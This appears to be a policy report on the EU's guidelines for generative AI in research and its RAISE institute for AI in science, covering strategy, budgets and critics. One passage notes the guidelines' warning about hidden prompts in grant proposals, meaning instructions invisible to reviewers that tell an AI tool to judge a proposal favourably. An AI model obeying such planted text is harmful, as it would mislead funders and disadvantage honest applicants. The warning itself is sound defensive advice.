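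### The Living Guidelines

By early 2024 there was so much guidance on using generative AI in research that researchers could find it hard to know which rules to follow. The European Research Area Forum, in which the Commission meets national governments and research organisations, therefore developed a common set of guidelines. BayFOR's *Guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2024) announced the first version on 21 March. The Commission calls the guidelines "living" because it intends to keep revising them, and it published new versions in April 2025 and May 2026.

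The latest guidance is the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), from DG RTD's unit for AI in science and critical technologies. Drafting them involved comparing existing rules from universities such as KU Leuven and Harvard, the publisher Elsevier, the German research funder DFG and others. The guidelines take their four main principles (reliability, honesty, respect and accountability) from the European academies' code of conduct for research integrity and also draw on the 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI.

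Researchers remain responsible for everything they publish, and they may not name an AI system as an author. They should check AI-generated citations and summaries, and keep unpublished work out of external tools unless they have assurances that nobody will reuse it. They should also disclose any substantial use of generative AI, which can include reviewing the literature, interpreting data or developing hypotheses, but not basic help with editing.

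The distinction is harder to apply in peer review, where the guidelines ask researchers to avoid substantial use. A reviewer may use AI to look up background information or clarify a concept, but not to help understand the main elements of a paper, and many reviewers will struggle to tell these uses apart.

Research organisations should train their staff, keep track of how they use AI and, where possible, run tools under their own control so that scientists can use confidential data safely. Funders should ask applicants to declare substantial use, and should not let generative AI assess the scientific content of proposals. They should also watch for hidden prompts, instructions that people cannot see but an AI tool may follow, such as an order to judge a proposal favourably. The warning suggests that the Commission expects funders to use AI on proposals for other purposes, such as summarising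 them.

None of this is binding. Funders can give the advice more force by making good practice a condition of their grants, as the guidelines recommend, but otherwise disclosure depends on researchers' honesty. Disclosure may also put researchers at a disadvantage. The European Commission cites research suggesting that readers can score a text lower when they know that AI helped to write it. It asks institutions and funders to create an atmosphere in which people can disclose without fear. This is sensible, but it gives little protection to applicants whose competitors don't disclose their use of AI.

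Humboldt University in Berlin sent the latest version of the guidelines to its researchers with a summary of the changes (Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines*), though this does not show that scientists follow them. In an opinion dated a few days after the first version appeared, the chief advisors asked for regular updates and more practical instructions that would not add to scientists' paperwork. The Commission has since provided the updates, although ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026) described the latest as limited and technical.

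In 2025 the Commission also promised an opinion from the EGE on AI in science. The group does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

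## The 2025 strategy for AI in science and the RAISE institute

### From a "CERN for AI" to a virtual institute

In July 2024, while seeking a second term as Commission President, Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" (Science|Business, 2025). In her written programme, she called the project a European AI Research Council and said Europe would pool its resources for AI as it had for particle physics. In her mission letters to Virkkunen and Zaharieva that September, she made the council their shared project and asked Zaharieva for a strategy on AI in science.

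The Commission opened a consultation on the strategy in April 2025. Researchers reported that they struggled to get enough computing power, or to use it well, and the Commission concluded that they often turned to private providers as a result. On 23 May the Council of the EU adopted conclusions titled "Towards the EU strategy on AI in science". The Commission later cited these conclusions as evidence that governments wanted a common European approach, though Council conclusions do not oblige any government to spend money.

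By the time the strategy appeared in October, the research council had become RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, and the physical centre had become a virtual institute linking existing laboratories. The Commission's chief scientific advisors had recommended a distributed institute the year before. Such an institute was also much easier to start than one like CERN, which has a treaty, a site, its own staff and yearly contributions from its member countries. The Commission could launch RAISE with ordinary Horizon Europe grants.

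CERN's members share machines that none of them could afford alone. The equivalent for AI would be a very large computer, but the Commission put that in a separate plan for AI gigafactories rather than in RAISE. RAISE also lacks the body that the advisors wanted for flexible research funding, because its money goes through the usual calls and agencies.

### The strategy of October 2025

The Commission adopted *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (COM(2025) 724) on 8 October 2025. The same day, it published the Apply AI Strategy, which covers the use of AI in industry and the public sector.

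The European Commission argued that Europe needed the strategy because it had lost its lead in using AI for research. Until 2017 European researchers published more papers using AI than those of any other region, but China and the United States have since overtaken them. The Commission put the EU's share of the world's AI computing capacity at less than 5%, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. It blamed the lost lead on scattered research efforts, poor access to computing power and data, and competition for talent.

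The strategy contains 24 actions, and the Commission scheduled 15 of them for the last quarter of 2025. Publishing the next Horizon Europe work programme dealt with several of these at once, which made the schedule less demanding. Other actions had little to do with grants, such as the Commission's promise to examine how the AI Act's research exemption affects spin-off companies. The Commission will report on the whole strategy by the end of 2027.

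Maria Cristina Russo, a director in DG RTD, told the Copenhagen summit in November 2025 that the United States and China were strong on AI but had no strategy for AI in science. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own strategy, which lists both countries among those with national initiatives on the subject.

### How RAISE should work

RAISE has two aims, science for AI and AI in science. The Commission expects each to help the other. For example, a problem in chemistry may require a new kind of model, which may then be useful in biology. To this end, RAISE should bring together four resources.

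- Talent: doctoral networks will train researchers to use AI in their own fields, and fellowships and exchanges will move people between laboratories.
- Computing power: researchers will use the AI Factories, which are public supercomputers with support staff, and later the much larger gigafactories. Selected EU-funded projects already get priority on the supercomputers without a second scientific review.
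- Data: RAISE will identify datasets that scientists lack and help to collect, clean and link them, working with the European Open Science Cloud, a federation of research data services.
- Funding: the Commission will coordinate its own calls and try to align national research agendas with them.

The last of these depends heavily on governments, which provide about 90% of public research funding in the EU.

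Most of the scientific work will take place in thematic networks of excellence, each a group of leading laboratories using AI in one field. A parallel network of "frontier AI labs" will work on AI itself. A €3 million grant from the 2025 work programme will at first pay for a secretariat to connect the parts. A high-level academic board will advise on scientific matters. The Commission also wants researchers, companies and national governments represented in RAISE's governance, but the strategy leaves open who would make decisions.

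DG RTD and DG CNECT divide this work much as they divide the rest of AI research, with the JRC in a supporting role.

| Task | Main Commission body |
|---|---|
| Strategy and policy for AI in science | DG RTD |
| Science for AI, under the Apply AI Strategy | DG CNECT |
| AI Factories and gigafactories | DG CNECT, with the supercomputing partnership EuroHPC |
| Testing AI models used in science | JRC, working with the AI Office |
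| Running the call for thematic networks | Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA) |

The JRC is to set up a hub by 2027 to evaluate how capable and trustworthy scientific AI models are. The AI Office's role matters because a general-purpose model that helps biologists may also fall under the AI Act. National governments are linked to RAISE through the AI Board, the committee of their representatives that the Act created.

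### An example: the materials-science network

The first networks are for materials science and for agriculture and environmental pollution. For materials, the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 14. Horizontal Activities* (2025) offers €15 million to a single consortium. At least half of its members must have a record of developing AI for research.

Suppose the members want a better material for batteries. Under the terms of the call, they would:

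1. agree on a research agenda and choose the problems where AI could help most;
2. combine their measurements and put them into formats that all of them can use;
3. train models on the data and set benchmarks so that other scientists can compare models;
4. make and test the most promising materials;
5. share the results with industry and the other RAISE networks, and bring in outside scientists through exchanges and summer schools.

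A separate call covers automated laboratories, in which a model selects an experiment, robots carry it out, and the model uses the result to select the next one, while people supervise. The Commission cites an estimate that such systems could identify and validate new materials more than 1,000 times faster than conventional methods. Even if the estimate is right, it covers only identifying and validating materials. A battery maker, for example, must still find a way to produce the material cheaply and safely.

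The network must keep at least 85% of the grant for its core members. It can pass the rest, at most €2.25 million, to outside laboratories in grants of up to €60,000, which is enough for 37 grants of the full size. If ten core members shared the remaining €12.75 million over four years, each would have about €320,000 a year, enough for a small team. Whether the network could train a large model would depend on how much time it could get on public supercomputers.

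### What the pilot costs

The Commission gave the pilot's budget as €108 million in the strategy and €107 million at the launch in Copenhagen a month later. The work programme, adopted on 11 December 2025, lists smaller amounts.

| Call | Budget | Projects expected | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network for materials science | €15 million | 1 | 21 April 2026 |
| Network for agriculture and pollution | €12.8 million | 1 | 21 April 2026 |
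| Doctoral networks | €30 million | – | 24 November 2026 |
| Automated laboratories, mainly for materials | €29 million | 3 | 2 February 2027 |
| Automated laboratories for food | €3 million | 1 | 2 February 2027 |
| Total | €89.8 million | | |

The total matches the "around EUR 90 million" in the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 1. General Introduction* (2025). However, the chapter that contains the calls describes the same five topics as a €100 million package, without explaining the difference.

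The missing €17 million is probably for science for AI. Ideal-ist's *Apply AI* lists a separate Cluster 4 call, which is a pilot for that side of RAISE. The Commission's announcements also support this explanation. In October, ERA Portal Austria (2025) reported €58 million for excellence and doctoral networks, which matches the table. By the launch, the figure had risen to €75 million, according to Dataconomy's *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science* (2025). The increase equals the missing €17 million, and adding the €32 million for automated laboratories to the €75 million gives €107 million.

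Press figures are harder to add up because they include earlier funding. The amounts Science|Business reported add up to €123 million, including the €3 million for the secretariat and a €30 million call for foundation models, which researchers train on data from a whole field and then adapt to particular tasks. CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, lists that call under 2025, so it probably falls outside the pilot.

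RAISE is a small part of what the EU spends on AI in science. The Commission expects to invest at least €775 million in it through the rest of the 2026-27 work programme. Together with the RAISE calls in the table, this comes to about €430 million a year, well below the €700 million the Commission counted for 2025. The figures may cover different parts of Horizon Europe, and €775 million is a minimum, but they show no progress towards the Commission's aim of doubling this spending by 2028.

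### The money for gigafactories

The Commission has also promised up to €600 million from Horizon Europe for gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. In return, scientists and start-ups should get dedicated access to them. The strategy also labels this money "RAISE pilot", but it is separate from the pilot's €107 million budget and will not pay for networks or doctoral students.

It also depends on gigafactories that Europe does not yet have. According to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), the plan was stalling when the summit took place in November 2026. Until the gigafactories open, researchers in RAISE will have to rely on the AI Factories.

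### Progress in 2026

The Commission has been slower to set up RAISE's governance than to publish its calls. It planned to establish the academic advisory board by the end of 2025 but was still calling for members in June 2026. It does not appear to have named the board by early December.

HaDEA's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science* (2025) confirms that the call for the first two networks closed on schedule in April. An update appeared on the EU's funding portal on 23 November, but the Commission does not seem to have announced any winners. It normally has eight months from a deadline to sign grants, which gives it until 21 December. The call for science for AI has closed too.

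The second AI in Science Summit took place in Dublin on 15 October, a month before the leaders' meeting. The Commission launched three online platforms there: the RAISE Hub, the RAISE Forum and the RAISE Observatory. EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026), an announcement from a European federation of research computing centres, describes the Hub as a single place to find people, data, computing power and expertise. The Hub responds to the chief scientific advisors' request to tell researchers what was already available. The Forum hosts discussions for working groups, including one on open science and trustworthy AI. The Commission also presented a revision of its Living Guidelines, which it called the most extensive so far.

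The summit's main announcement, covered in Commission press release IP/26/2175, was a scheme for pledges from companies and foundations. The first to sign up were Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind, Elsevier, Frontiers, Sanofi and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Signatories can offer money, computing time, software licences, data, access to models or training. Each must show sustained support for AI in science beyond its direct commercial interests, and the Commission will review progress every year.

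That condition will be hard to enforce. Nvidia sells AI chips and Elsevier sells journals and research software, so free access to their products may also win them future customers. The Commission had warned in the strategy that relying on private providers locks scientists into their products. Pledges of computing time or licences could make this worse unless researchers can take their data and models elsewhere when the free access ends.

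The Commission does not appear to have put a total value on the pledges. A week earlier, five American companies, including Nvidia and Google, had promised $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science (Constantin, 2026, *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*). Much of that is credit for the companies' own services, which costs them less than its face value, but at recent exchange rates the $2.4 billion is still about 19 times the budget of the RAISE pilot.

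The most specific European commitment was a partnership between Mistral and CERN to develop what they describe as the largest foundation model in physics.

### The critics in Copenhagen

Many of the scientists and lobbyists at the Copenhagen summit welcomed the new calls but were unsure what RAISE was. Nathan Benaich, an investor and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report, told Science|Business that after three sessions on it he still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms". Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called it "a process rather than a structure". He agreed that Europe needed closer coordination, but pointed out that some fields lacked data while others lacked computing power or trained people.

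Russo replied that RAISE was about "connecting the dots" between scientists, and would not be a new physical institute. She said it would give a biologist in Copenhagen, a climate scientist in Warsaw and a humanities scholar in Rome access to large-scale AI. The work programme has since made it a little clearer what biologists and climate scientists will get. Humanities scholars can expect much less, because the thematic networks and automated laboratories, unlike the doctoral networks, are not open to all disciplines.

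Benaich also thought that EU investments in AI were always 10 to 100 times too small. Supporters of the strategy worried about money too. Kurt Deketelaere of the League of European Research Universities called it visionary but said that it needed timely and sustained funding. Jan Palmowski of the Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities accepted a small budget for a pilot, as long as "much more ambitious funding" followed. The Commission has responded that it will expand RAISE from 2028. For now, the critics are right about the scale, because €15 million is enough to organise a field's laboratories and data but not to build a model that competes with those of the largest companies.

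Thomas Riisgaard Hansen of Digital Research Centre Denmark wanted the money to be available "tomorrow", but Liviu Știrbăț, the head of DG RTD's unit for AI in science, emphasised the Commission's longer-term plans. He said that it was not trying to "chase the train now" but preparing to lead in the next generation of AI. This may be a reasonable research strategy, but it does not help a scientist who needs computing time this year.

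The calls have nevertheless moved faster than the critics feared. At the time of the summit, projects seemed unlikely to start before 2028 or 2029. If the Commission keeps to its eight-month limit, it will sign the last grants in the table by early October 2027. This is still two years after the strategy, and doctoral networks will then need time to recruit students.

Zaharieva accepted the criticism about rigidity and said she wanted to let projects change course. The 2026-27 work programme partly addresses this. The Commission made its topics less prescriptive and cut the text by a third compared with the 2023-24 programme, and applicants to the RAISE calls can choose their own methods. But this flexibility applies before the grant begins, whereas the scientists in Copenhagen wanted freedom to respond to new technology during a project.

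### RAISE and the moonshot after 2027

The pilot's successor depends on the next Framework Programme, which runs from 2028 to 2034. The Commission plans to build the full version of RAISE with governments and companies from 2028, and has said it will "aim" to provide significant and dedicated funding. Its proposal for the programme also includes the large project on next-generation AI, which it calls a "moonshot". The RAISE networks are supposed to prepare for the moonshot by bringing AI researchers and other scientists together.

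Neither RAISE nor the moonshot has a guaranteed budget. Even if national governments agree to the larger programme that Parliament wants, this would not by itself reserve any money for RAISE. The moonshot could also change, because Parliament and the Council can amend the proposal.

No follow-up funding is planned "at present" for the first networks, according to slides on the Slovenian government's website, GOV.SI's *AI in Science RAISE 2026*. A draft amendment to the 2026-27 work programme kept the existing RAISE calls and added about €193 million for "bridging actions", partly to prepare for the next programme, according to Euresearch's *Horizon Europe 2026–27 Work Programmes*. Euresearch does not list new money for RAISE among the main additions. A consortium that starts work in 2027 will therefore have to hire people and build shared datasets before it knows who will pay to maintain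 them.
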